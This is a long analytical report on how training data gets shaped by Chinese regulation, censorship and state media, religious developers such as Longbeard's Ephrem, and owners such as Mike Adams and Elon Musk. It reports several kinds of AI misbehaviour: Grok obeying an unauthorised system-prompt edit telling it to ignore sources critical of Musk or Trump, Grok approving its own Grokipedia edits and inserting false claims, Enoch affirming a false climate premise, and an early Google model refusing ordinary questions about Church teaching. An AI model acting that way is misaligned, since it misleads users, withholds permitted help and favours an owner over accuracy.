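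A corpus can also pass while containing a lot of forbidden text. In a corpus the size of the Olmo 3 web mix, 4% would be 126 million documents. The limit covers all the risks together, so the forbidden text in a passing corpus could be mostly copyright violations or could include a lot of political dissent. A developer that wanted a model with no knowledge of a banned subject would have to filter far more thoroughly than the standards require.

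The result of the software check depends mostly on the software and little on chance, because 10% of a large corpus is a very large sample. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of clean documents would fail a clean corpus, since only 97% of it would appear clean. But if the company had already filtered the corpus with the same classifier at the same threshold, the classifier would flag nothing, and the corpus would pass however much the classifier had missed. Neither standard requires the company to use different software for filtering and checking.

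Both checks measure only what the filter missed. A company that deleted every page mentioning Taiwan would face no penalty for removing the harmless ones, and its pass rate might even improve. The list of questions that a model may not refuse partly offsets this, but a model can answer a question badly without refusing it. It is therefore safest for a company to remove too much, at least until the model's quality suffers.

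### Rules for human-like AI services

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality, such as companion chatbots. According to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), the draft would require providers' datasets to fit the core socialist values and "embody the excellent traditional Chinese culture". Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* said it would be a major challenge to turn this requirement into concrete compliance steps.

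The rules became final on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July. The full text, available in Japanese translation as the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), keeps the draft's political wording but drops its cultural wording. Article 11 now requires training data to have lawful sources and to conform to laws, administrative regulations and the core socialist values.

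The deletion makes the rule much easier to follow. Hardly any text about organic chemistry embodies traditional Chinese culture, so a strict reading of the draft would have excluded most of what a model needs to learn. That text does conform to the core socialist values in the sense that it doesn't violate them. A provider can probably satisfy the final wording by removing forbidden text, without having to show that the rest has ideological merit.

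The final rules also address training data more directly than the 2023 measures. Article 4 of those measures applies the core values to providing and using a service, whereas Article 11 of the final rules applies them to the training data and mentions pretraining by name. However, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the final rules cover only services that offer continuing emotional interaction, and exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research.

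Before launch, providers must submit a safety assessment that covers how they handle training data. They must submit another when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Where no other law sets a penalty, fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if a violation harms someone's life or health. These fines are small for a large company, which would probably care more about the regulators' power to order it to stop providing the service.

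### The stated reasons, and doubts about enforcement

The government presents these rules as safety policy. According to the introduction to the data standard, training data directly determine the quality and safety of what a model generates, and the ways companies collect and process the data carry risks. The safety standard cites the spread of generative AI and the new cybersecurity risks it brought. In *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, an article in the official *Science and Technology Daily*, Chen (2026) also lists national security, the public interest and the protection of people's rights as aims of the companion rules.

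These reasons are convincing for much of the list, because a model can repeat private details from its training text and a companion chatbot can harm a lonely teenager. They are less convincing for the political entries, because neither standard explains why training on an accurate article that harms the national image makes a model unsafe for its users.

It is also unclear how closely companies follow these rules. In a note on the safety standard, CSET's translators doubt that the government can enforce the more stringent measures, given the cutthroat competition and rapid release of new models in the Chinese AI industry. They single out the added detail on personal information and copyright, so their doubt may apply less to political content. A regulator can quickly test a chatbot's political answers, but to check the pretraining data it needs access to the corpus and the company's records.

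That difference gives companies a reason to put their effort into post-training, where results are easy to demonstrate. Outsiders can't tell whether they have done so, because neither standard makes companies publish their filtering records. DeepSeek helped draft the safety standard, yet Stranisci and Hardmeier found that its report on DeepSeek-V3 described no method for removing harmful text. The report came out before the standard took effect.

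### Censorship before the crawl

A developer that ignored both standards would still be training on a Chinese web that censors had shaped. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) studied the effect by comparing two sources of training text, Chinese-language Wikipedia and Baidu Baike. The government has blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia on the mainland since May 2015. Baidu Baike is a domestic encyclopedia with about 16 times as many entries. Baidu reviews every edit before publication and requires editors to register their real names. On sensitive subjects such as national leaders, it allows only government media as sources. When the researchers tried to create an entry for the "June Fourth Movement", the 1989 protests, the site returned an error.

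They used word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of 300 numbers, or vector. Training adjusts the numbers so that words used in similar contexts have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how closely associated the words are in the text. Other researchers had already trained embeddings on each encyclopedia with the same algorithm, which kept the method constant.

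Yang and Roberts chose ten categories. For most of them, native speakers picked a central word, such as "election", and the researchers took the 50 nearest words in each encyclopedia. They then kept the synonyms and narrower terms, such as "universal suffrage" and "referendum". For historical events and for people the Party denounces, they used names. Each target word *t* received a score:

*s*(*t*) = average cosine with positive words − average cosine with negative words

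For example, if "democracy" had an average cosine similarity of 0.20 with the positive words and 0.15 with the negative ones, it would score 0.05. Yang and Roberts ran the test with two sets of positive and negative words. The first followed Party propaganda, with words for stability and prosperity as positive and words for chaos and decline as negative. The second came from a general dictionary of favourable and unfavourable terms.

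The table gives the difference between the encyclopedias in standard deviations. A negative number means that Baidu Baike portrayed the category more negatively than Wikipedia did, and "n.s." marks results not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Category | Propaganda words | General words |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 (n.s.) |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Elections | −0.27 (n.s.) | −0.33 |
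| Protest and petition | −0.66 | −0.09 (n.s.) |
| People the Party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 (n.s.) |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Surveillance | 0.09 (n.s.) | 0.73 |
| Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| Historical events | 0.14 (n.s.) | 0.27 |
| Party and state leaders | 0.59 | 1.17 |

Eighteen of the twenty differences go in the direction the researchers predicted, and fourteen of those are significant. The clearest exception is the people the Party denounces, such as Liu Xiaobo and the Dalai Lama, who scored more favourably in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia on the general words. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike has too little text about them to create strong associations. Wikipedia is much smaller, but for two thirds of these people it had more pages linking to them. If Yang and Roberts are right, leaving a person out has a different effect from describing them badly, because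 the model has little text from which to learn either a good or a bad association.

To see whether the difference mattered in practice, they trained programs to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same training headlines and labels each time and changing only the embeddings. On a test set of politically sensitive headlines, accuracy was nearly identical (82.8% with Baidu Baike and 81.6% with Wikipedia for the best type of program), so overall accuracy did not reveal that the errors differed. With Baidu Baike, the programs rated headlines about freedom and protest more negatively and those about Chinese leaders more positively. In one headline, Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, wished Hong Kong democracy like Taiwan's. A program using Baidu Baike labeled it negative, while human readers and the Wikipedia version labeled it positive.

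The gaps for freedom and protest shrank by more than half with the most accurate type of program, and there was no clear difference for surveillance or social control. The study also can't isolate censorship as the cause, as Yang and Roberts acknowledge, because the two encyclopedias have different editors who know and care about different things. Part of the gap might exist even if Baidu stopped reviewing edits. But censorship also affects who chooses to write, so no comparison of existing sites could fully separate its effect from that of differences between editors.

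These findings suggest that the 5% rule affects sources unevenly. A mainland site has usually been censored already, so it should pass easily. A Taiwanese newspaper that covers Beijing critically is much more likely to fail, which would exclude even its football results.

State media further distort training data by filling the gaps that censorship leaves. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that governments influence models by shaping what training text gets produced. The researchers searched CulturaX, a public multilingual web corpus, for five-word sequences that also appeared in Chinese state-coordinated media. About 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. The rate rose to 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, which are subjects the government cares about.

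Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama-2-13b, an open model from Meta, on state-coordinated media. After as few as 6,400 documents, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model in nearly 80% of comparisons when prompted in Chinese. The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems. The experiment is better evidence of cause than the encyclopedia comparison, because the researchers changed the training text themselves. It may overstate the effect in ordinary pretraining, where the same documents would be scattered among billions of others rather than coming last.

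Commercial models show a pattern consistent with the experiment. Nine people compared answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English without knowing which language each answer came from, and rated the Chinese one as more favourable to China's government in 75.3% of cases. The models also completed distinctive state-media phrases 3–10% of the time, at least as often as phrases from general web text. Those tests date from 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing, one of the study's authors, later repeated the phrase test on newer models, which completed the phrases substantially more often.

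Waight and colleagues found a similar pattern across 37 countries, each with a language spoken mainly there. Where the press was less free, models answered more favourably about the government in the local language than in English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same result for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. The cross-country evidence is only a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ in many other ways, including how much their people write online. But it fits the experiment, and it means a government can influence a model whose developer doesn't have to follow its rules.

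## Ephrem and other religious language models

Unlike the Chinese government, religious groups cannot order developers to change their training data, so some that object to the outputs of general models are building their own. The most ambitious attempt is Ephrem, a small Catholic model from Longbeard. The company's founder, Matthew Sanders, is a convert to Catholicism who believes that no one can make another company's model reliably Catholic, so Longbeard trains Ephrem from scratch. Longbeard plans to release the model to the public in 2027, according to ThePrint's *New AI platform for Catholics will answer spiritual questions, offer readings* (2026).

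### Why Sanders wants to train from scratch

Sanders gave his reasons in The Cognitive Revolution's *What is Catholic AI?*, a podcast interview published on 8 November 2025. He drew much of his argument from Longbeard's experience running a chatbot, Magisterium AI, on other companies' models. An early Google model refused to answer some questions about Church teaching, so Longbeard dropped it. Longbeard also tried fine-tuning, a form of post-training in which a developer trains an existing model on its own examples. Sanders said that this damaged the model and failed on unusual questions.

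Sanders worries more about what a general model keeps from its original corpus. It has learned many value systems, and it predicts which one a user wants to hear. He fears that such a model will answer faithfully 99% of the time and then say something "crazy" that ends up on Twitter. Longbeard works with bishops' conferences, so it could lose a lot of trust over one bad answer.

In a London lecture in December 2025, Sanders compared training data to a diet. He said that general models have consumed every Reddit thread and conspiracy theory, and so "reason with the logic of the crowd". He claimed that the Church's texts, by contrast, do not contradict one another, which makes them efficient to learn from, and that a small model could therefore reason deeply without a billion-dollar data centre.

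Microsoft's Phi models, which he cites, support his point about curation, since they performed well for their size after training on heavily filtered and synthetic text. But his claim about consistency is weak. Until 2018 the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, allowed the death penalty in rare cases, and it now calls the practice inadmissible. A model trained on both versions has to learn which one is in force. Thomas Aquinas also opens each article of his *Summa Theologiae* with objections to the position he is about to defend. Even a purely Catholic corpus therefore contains many of the ideas that a Catholic filter might be meant to keep out, and a model trained on the *Summa* learns to write the objections too.

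### The need for outside data

By the time of the interview, Longbeard had trained two versions and was preparing a third. Ephrem 2 has 3 billion parameters, or weights. Sanders said that models learn to reason and to understand many languages only from large amounts of text, so Longbeard had to add outside datasets to its Catholic one.

By a rough calculation, Magisterium AI's library could supply only a small share of the text needed to train a model of this size. It held about 28,000 documents, which would total 4.2 billion tokens if every one were a full-length book of 150,000 tokens. A rule of thumb from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla research is to use about 20 tokens per parameter, or 60 billion for this model, and developers of small models now often use far more. The library would supply 7% of the 60 billion, and probably much less, because many of its documents are short homilies and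 addresses.

Hobbyists have trained models on scripture alone. One of these, Temple2, is listed on AlphaNeural. It has about 63 million parameters and was trained on 10.9 million tokens of Christian scripture, under 1% of the amount the same rule would suggest even for a model this small. Its maker presents it as a successor to a program that printed random words from the Bible, and doesn't expect it to give advice.

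Sanders told The Cognitive Revolution that he has no problem with Longbeard adding mathematics, code or other subjects where people can verify the answers. He would avoid the humanities, partly because no one can establish which of two poems is better, and let the Catholic intellectual tradition stand on its own. He also described having to compromise on languages, perhaps settling for six when he wanted twenty. Magisterium AI, which runs on a general model, communicates in more than 50.

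By this account, Ephrem's corpus has a worldview-driven filter. Longbeard would presumably keep a page of moral philosophy arguing from Catholic premises and drop an equally good page arguing from secular ones. But the filter can't cover everything, because a model that learns Korean from Korean text also learns what Korean writers think about marriage, money and death.

Longbeard tries to deal with this in post-training. Sanders described teaching the model to take its knowledge from the parameters that hold Catholic material and to use the others only for skills such as understanding Korean. He called the process "messy", which is unsurprising because models don't generally store language and belief in separate parameters. Any secular views that came in with the outside data would then be suppressed rather than excluded. Sanders distrusts suppression in general models, although Ephrem presumably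 has much less to suppress.

The evidence that Ephrem works comes from Longbeard. Sanders said that Ephrem 2 outscored every comparable model on the company's "fidelity benchmarks" by an order of magnitude, then corrected this to 50%. He gave no scores, so the improvement could be from 40 to 60 or from 60 to 90. He also spoke of training the model "according to a very specific eval set". If the benchmark questions guided the training, the result overstates how well Ephrem would answer new ones. A doctrinal score also doesn't measure how much the filtering reduced general ability. Measuring that requires the kind of controlled experiment described later. To support Sanders's case for training from scratch, Longbeard would need to compare Ephrem with a general model of the same size that had received equally careful post-training.

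An outside test would help. *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization* (Shiner, 2026) reports Sanders's proposal that the Vatican's new commission on AI help establish "an authoritative Catholic benchmark". The interview appeared in *Crux*, a Catholic news site that Longbeard has sponsored for many years.

Even a finished Ephrem would depend on general models. In the London lecture, Sanders described it as a small model running on a family's own computer. When a question was too hard, Ephrem would remove the user's identity, send the question to a large commercial model, and compare the reply with Catholic texts. If the reply treated suffering as meaningless, for example, Ephrem would add that the Church teaches it can be redemptive. Ephrem would therefore have to detect when a question was too hard for it and recognise a utilitarian argument in the larger model's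 reply, which might be harder for a model trained on few such arguments.

### Magisterium AI and "trained only on Church documents"

News reports often describe Magisterium AI as if it were already the model Sanders is trying to build. The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025) says the model's only sources are 27,000 Church-related documents. ThePrint says the tool "has been trained on" more than 32,000 doctrines and teachings.

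Magisterium AI uses retrieval. The Church documents are in its library, and another company's general model reads the relevant passages and writes an answer that cites them. In the 2025 interview, Sanders said that the model was "OSS", which probably meant OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Forbes' *This Startup Is Building ChatGPT For Catholics* says that the system relies on Gemini and GPT models. These accounts may describe different dates, since Longbeard has changed models several times. It could do so without rebuilding the library because the library is separate from the model.

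Sanders says that Magisterium AI does not search the open internet when it answers. That can be true even though the underlying model learned from a great deal of the internet. This general training lets the model understand a question in Portuguese, follow an argument and apply an old principle to a new case. For instance, the podcast's host asked whether he should take a drug that would give him a thousand healthy years, and the system told him not to. The Church is unlikely to have a document on that drug, so the model had to reason from more general teaching.

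Longbeard's first library had about 600 documents, including the Catechism and the Code of Canon Law, but the company found early on that users often wanted advice about their own lives. It added homilies and papal addresses, in which popes had already applied doctrine to ordinary situations, and Sanders said the answers improved greatly. Longbeard got this benefit of curation without excluding anything from the model's training.

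### What other religious developers disclose

Dominion, a Christian assistant co-founded by a Southern Baptist pastor, launched in November 2025. Its co-founder Brandon Maddick told Baptist News Global that it "is trained on selected theological texts, verses, catechisms and traditional logic". He also described separate AI components that check answers and that users cannot talk to. He did not name a base model or say what, if anything, the company had excluded from the training data. Dominion had about 300 users soon after launch, and subscriptions started at $15 a month. It can also write code and teach languages. Given its small user base and these general skills, the company most likely started with someone else's general model and added religious text and guardrails.

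Gloo, a Colorado technology company that serves churches, built the Christian-Aligned Large Language Model, or CALLM. According to MissionsBox's *A Large Language Model for Christian AI*, its content includes material from 70 years of the magazine *Christianity Today* and from Ligonier, a Reformed teaching ministry. Gloo's staff contrast these curated sources with the unreliable internet text behind other models. But they describe only what they added, and don't explain whether CALLM was trained on this content or looks it up.

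Religious text added to an existing model may make up only a small share of its total training data. Featherless' *Alef Biblical 1.5B Base* openly documents a Brazilian model made by continued pretraining on about 368 million tokens of devotionals, Bible translations and theology. Its developers started from a Portuguese version of Alibaba's Qwen, which had already been trained on a far larger general corpus.

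The two Gulf state projects are much larger, and their main purpose is to improve AI in Arabic. Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority developed ALLaM, partly by training Meta's Llama 2 further on Arabic and English text. Its 2024 technical paper lists books on religion among the Arabic sources, alongside law, literature and news. The first version of Qatar's Fanar included a model trained from scratch, another built on Gemma, Google's family of open models, and a retrieval system for Islamic questions. Fanar 2.0 builds on Gemma, so Google chose the data for its initial training.

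| Model | How the religious material gets in | Text excluded on religious grounds? |
|---|---|---|
| Ephrem | Training from scratch, with outside data added | Yes, by Sanders's account |
| Magisterium AI | Retrieval | No, material only added |
| Dominion | "Trained on" theological texts, method unclear | Not disclosed |
| CALLM | Licensed Christian content, method unclear | None disclosed, material added |
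| ALLaM | Religious books within a general corpus | None known |
| Fanar 2.0 | Further training of Gemma, plus retrieval | None known |

Models specialised for a religious tradition aren't necessarily the most accurate on it. *Sacred or Synthetic?* tested models on Islamic legal rulings from the four main Sunni schools, in Arabic and English. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o was the most accurate. Fanar, a specialised model, and Google's Gemini were among the best at declining to answer when they should. Declining may matter as much as accuracy to someone seeking a ruling, because a confident wrong answer could lead them to break a religious obligation.

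### Do general models give secular answers by default?

Religious developers often justify their work by saying that general models leave religion out. Two studies from 2026 support this complaint, though the design of each enlarges the effect.

*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Gloo, tested 20 models on 807 questions about seven areas of life, including health, money, relationships and faith. AI judges graded the answers from 0 to 100, once with a pluralistic rubric and once with a Christian one. Scores were about 17 points lower under the Christian rubric, and 31 points lower on faith. The paper concludes that the models default to "Procedural Secularism": they avoid theological commitments, put individual autonomy first and use the language of therapy or consensus.

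Much of that fall comes from the change of rubric. The Christian version rewards answers that bring in theology unprompted, so sound advice on a household budget could lose points for not mentioning stewardship. The scoring method also combines criteria with a geometric mean, which magnifies the effect of a low mark. If three criteria each scored 80 and one then fell to 20, an ordinary average would drop from 80 to 60, but the geometric mean would drop to about 50. A Buddhist or Marxist rubric would probably lower the scores too. The result shows that general models don't answer as committed Christians would, and few people would have expected them to.

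Gloo also has a commercial interest in the finding. All four authors work there, and one of them, Steele Billings, has promoted CALLM to developers. Churches that conclude general models are unfit for spiritual questions become potential customers for a Christian model.

The second study has a better baseline because it included asking the public what they expected. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 150 questions about matters such as grief, infidelity and honesty, none directly about religion. The researchers told an AI judge to give credit for any mention of a religion, religious practice or religious leader. On average, only 8.4% of answers received credit.

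The researchers also surveyed 1,125 American adults, who each rated ten questions on whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* and Deseret News (2026) reported these results by topic:

| Topic | People expecting religion | Model answers mentioning it |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
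| Personal ethics | 45% | 5% |
| Existential questions | 53% | 3% |

The team measured these gaps on the 150 questions, out of an initial 343, with the largest mismatch between people and models. That selection guaranteed a wide gap, so the results are not estimates for everyday questions in general. The full set of 343 gives a fairer result: the correlation between people's expectations and the models' behaviour was only 0.257. It would have been much higher if the models had followed people's expectations.

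The survey's wording may also have raised people's expectations. It introduced the items as "ethical, moral or religious questions" that might come up between "two ordinary people". Someone might expect a friend to mention prayer after a death and still not want a chatbot to do it. The average rating was about 3 ("maybe") on a five-point scale.

Some of the scoring is debatable too. The paper presents 13.8 billion years as an incomplete answer to "How old is the universe?" because it leaves out creation narratives, though many religious people would consider it complete. A reply to someone who regretted past mistakes scored zero even though it suggested talking to a "spiritual advisor" and the rubric was supposed to credit any religious leader.

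The abstract says that models mention religion more readily on abstract existential questions than on practical ones such as grief. The figures in the press reports suggest the opposite, and the paper's own results section reports higher rates for grief than for meaning and purpose. The overall finding doesn't depend on that claim, because even on grief, where models mentioned religion most, they did so in about one answer in six.

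Wingate and colleagues say they found no evidence that the models are hostile to religion. In a companion study on religious conversion, nearly every model leaned in favour of Catholicism and against Jehovah's Witnesses, according to Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026). Axios reports that the models also leaned against atheism and agnosticism. So a model may rarely bring up religion in everyday advice and still encourage a user who is thinking of becoming Catholic.

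Both studies measured finished models, and neither traces the secular default to pretraining. Skytland and colleagues suspect training objectives that favour broad acceptability, while Wingate and colleagues suggest that safety policies and response habits may favour secular or therapeutic advice. If they are right, the models already contain plenty of information about religion, and a developer could change the default with different post-training or even a different prompt. *FaithfulBench* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding scripture to a model's input raised its score on a test of virtue, but only for larger models. That result supports giving a large general model the right texts, as Magisterium AI does, over training a small model like Ephrem on restricted data.

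## Enoch and Grok: text sorted or rewritten to match an owner's views

Mike Adams and Elon Musk set their own standards for training text, whereas a Catholic developer can point to doctrine that existed long before the model. Adams, who runs the alternative-health sites Natural News and Brighteon, selects text that agrees with his views on medicine and politics. Musk has proposed having a model rewrite the text before a new model trains on it.

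### Adams's Neo, Enoch and BrightLearn

Adams announced his chatbot project in late 2023. The surgeon David Gorski described the plan in Respectful Insolence's *A quack is launching his own AI chatbot in 2024* (2023), which is hostile to Adams but quotes him heavily. Adams promised to release a free model by the end of March 2024 that people could run on their own computers. He would base it on "open-source systems" and add millions of documents by more than 1,000 authors. He said Google had wiped out the truth about nutrition and alternative medicine, and he called Wikipedia a tool of the CIA.

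Gorski objected that a few million documents is very little text for training a language model. That would be a serious problem for pretraining from scratch, but Adams made his early models, called Neo, by retraining open base models whose output reflects views he rejects. Retraining needs far less text, but it leaves most of the original models' knowledge in place, presumably including a lot of mainstream medicine.

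Enoch, the successor to Neo, went online in July 2025 as a free service. Adams said that his company had built it for around $2 million, and that no other AI tells the truth about vaccines, climate and rigged elections. Enoch is most likely a retrained open model, because Adams planned from the start to use open-source systems and had already done so with Neo. Other evidence is less clear. Holehouse, who interviewed Adams on the *Man in America* podcast in January 2025, introduced Enoch as Adams's own massive AI model, which could mean either a new model or a retrained one. The budget is also consistent with either, since $2 million is about three quarters of what Ettinger and colleagues estimated for training their 32-billion-parameter model.

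The evidence for how well Enoch works comes from Adams, who says it beats ChatGPT on "reality-based scoring". If the score measures agreement with what Adams considers real, a model trained on his documents should win easily. In one demonstration, he asked Enoch to explain why climate change is a junk-science hoax, and it repeated the false premise, answering that climate change "is indeed" one. In another, Enoch gave instructions for making a rosemary tincture, which many general models could also do.

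A useful test would put neutral questions to Enoch and to the model it started from, in many wordings. If Enoch denied climate change only in response to leading questions, the retraining would have changed little. There don't seem to be any independent tests of this kind.

BrightLearn, Adams's library project, sorts text by worldview. Adams wrote a value system, and an AI model scores books by how well they agree with it. He expects to keep 5–10% of them. Ordinary pipelines can discard an even larger share of web pages, but BrightLearn rejects books because they disagree with Adams's values. It would presumably reject a careful book arguing that vaccines are safe and accept an equally careful one arguing the opposite.

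However, BrightLearn is a retrieval system, like Magisterium AI, so sorting the books doesn't remove anything from the weights of the model that reads them. The model that sorts them must also interpret the rejected books well enough to detect that they conflict with Adams's values.

Adams could later use the library as training data, but it would be small. He would have to sort at least four million books to pretrain a model the size of Ephrem 2 from the library alone, on the same assumptions as the estimate for that model.

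### Musk's plan for Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, makes the chatbot Grok. In June 2025 Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and that models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage". The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"* reports that he proposed using the next version of Grok to rewrite that corpus, "adding missing information and deleting errors", and then retraining on the result.

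Musk also asked users of his social network, X, to post "divisive facts" for Grok's training, which he defined as "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Even if every submission were true, the selection could mislead a model. Accurate reports about crimes by immigrants, with no reports about crimes by anyone else, would teach it something false about who commits crime. The replies would be a tiny part of a pretraining corpus. If 100,000 people each wrote 50 tokens, their replies would make up about a millionth of a corpus of five trillion tokens. They would have much more influence as examples in post-training.

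Musk's company, xAI, had already changed Grok's answers by simpler means. In February 2025, according to The Decoder, an employee edited the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation. The employee told Grok to ignore sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. xAI called the change unauthorised and reversed it. Such an edit takes minutes and does not change the training data, so a political shift in Grok's answers is not evidence that Musk has carried out the rewriting plan.

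Since then, Musk has mostly talked about adding training data. In July 2026 he said that Grok's next model would be further trained on SpaceX's engineering data, according to IT之家's *马斯克：SpaceX的工程数据将被用于训练Grok大模型* (2026). He would exclude material covered by American arms-export rules, which is a legal filter rather than a worldview-driven one. In August he extended the plan to everything SpaceX has produced in 25 years, this time for Grok 5, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). Grok 5 was still unreleased in early December. SpaceX has also discussed buying customer records from defunct startups, according to Constantin's *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (2026).

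None of these reports describes a corpus rewritten by Grok, and there is no clear public evidence that xAI has trained on one. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because the company fights to keep its data secret. In December 2025 it sued to block AB 2013, a California law on training-data disclosure, arguing that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). *Musk fails to block California data disclosure law* reports that a court refused to suspend the law while the case continued. CAIDP, a campaign group, expected a ruling on xAI's appeal later in 2026, according to its page *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*.

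Even full compliance might not show how a developer had rewritten its training text. The law requires a "high-level summary", which according to Mondaq must say whether the developer used AI-generated data. A developer could truthfully answer yes whether it had used AI to correct the grammar of old web pages or to reverse their conclusions.

### Grokipedia as a visible example

Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI launched on 27 October 2025, is an example of Grok rewriting a reference work. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk's stated aim was to remove falsehoods and correct half-truths. Musk said that programmers told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete". This is close to the June plan, but the result is a website, and its publication doesn't show that xAI trains on it.

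Grokipedia opened with about 885,000 articles. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared nearly all of them with Wikipedia and found that the site was highly derivative but cited more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that more than half of the entries largely follow Wikipedia. A smaller group of entries is heavily rewritten, and these often concern sensitive subjects.

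DiResta, in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, quotes Indicator's figures for controversial subjects:

| Share of controversial pages citing at least one | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| "Generally unreliable" source | 85.3% | 53% |
| "Blacklisted" source | nearly 22% | 2.0% |

Part of this gap may come from length, because a page with more citations has more chances to include a bad one. If citations on both sites were equally likely to be unreliable, Grokipedia's pages would need only about two and a half times as many citations to raise 53% to 85%. They would need about twelve times as many to raise 2% to 22%, so length is much less likely to explain the gap in blacklisted sources. But Wikipedia's software generally blocks new links to blacklisted sites, which keeps its figure low. Both rows also rely on the judgements of Wikipedia's editors, whom Musk accuses of bias.

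Checks of the articles' claims avoid that problem. PolitiFact reviewed several entries and found that where the wording differed from Wikipedia's, the new material lacked references, cited sources that didn't support it, or made misleading or opinionated claims. Grokipedia also often removed context. In *Grokipedia*, Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger traced several errors to bad sources that Grok had followed without comparing them with better ones. He found the writing readable, if often insipid.

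Grok also controls later changes. Readers can suggest edits, but Grok approves or rejects them, and it makes suggestions of its own. By early 2026, Grok's suggestions made up more than three quarters of the total, according to the Tow Center analysis in CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). Grok accepted about two thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people. It suggested adding to Musk's entry that he had never appeared in the Jeffrey Epstein files, although the latest batch, released a day earlier, mentioned him several times.

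Grokipedia's editing then stopped. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, examined 225,496 suggested edits on 34,519 pages and found no decision dated within the previous three months. To check whether Grok was just avoiding sensitive subjects, they suggested adding SpaceX's stock-market launch in June, and that suggestion stalled too. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the article text. By August the site had more than six million articles and 13,002 suggestions awaiting a decision.

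Grok resumed work in late September. Монахова, in *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска*, reports that Grok had rechecked the pages on Barack Obama and Musk. IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026) describes a redesign on 1 October and reports that the site was accepting edits again. The blogger Camestros Felapton (2026), in *Slopopedia lurches back*, found that prominent pages were up to date but less notable ones had many errors.

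The most balanced assessment is *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026), in which the journalist Bill Adair reviewed Grokipedia's two articles about himself. He counted 32 errors in the 5,600-word article under his own name and none in Wikipedia's 700-word version. Only seven of the 32 were details that Grok seemed to have invented. But he thought Wikipedia's article dwelt on trivial events and lacked any criticism of his work. He also thought Grok is good at finding obscure material online and can add balance to articles that need it. One person's biography is a very small sample, but Adair could check his own more thoroughly than most readers could.

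### How rewriting differs from deletion

Deletion can leave a corpus lopsided, but rewriting can add false sentences to it. Adair's other article merged him with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002, describing a Pulitzer Prize winner who had briefly managed the Chicago White Sox. A model trained on that article would learn a false biography, whereas a model trained after a filter had deleted the pages about both men would just have less information about them.

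Rewriting also makes agreement between sources weaker evidence. Suppose five newspapers independently report which of two parties started a riot, and each is right 80% of the time. If all five name the same party and both parties were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the reports are right are 0.8⁵ to 0.2⁵, or 1,024 to 1. Now suppose that one model, also right 80% of the time, rewrites all five reports to match its own conclusion. The odds are then only 4 to 1. The reports are unanimous in both cases, and nothing in the text used to train a new model shows that the rewritten ones reflect a single judgement.

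The same thing can happen across companies. The Verge's *ChatGPT isn't the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk's Grokipedia* found that tools from Google, Perplexity and Microsoft cited Grokipedia. Someone who checks a claim from Grok against another chatbot may get Grok's own text back as apparent confirmation. DiResta and Robertson report an estimate of 356,000 Grokipedia citations across AI systems, about 1.4% of Wikipedia's 25 million.

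Those citations come from retrieval, but the articles could also enter other developers' training data. Six million articles would be only about 0.2% of the web documents in a corpus the size of the Olmo 3 mix. But a quality classifier that favours clear explanations might rank them highly, and removing near-copies wouldn't remove an article that Grok had thoroughly reworded.

The original wording matters too, even when it is wrong. A geology textbook from 1912 might state that continents do not move, and a correcting model would presumably change this to say that they do. But a model trained on the corrected book would lose evidence of what geologists believed in 1912, and might be less able to explain why Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift met resistance. The same applies to propaganda, court testimony and old medical advice, which are useful partly as records of what people said.

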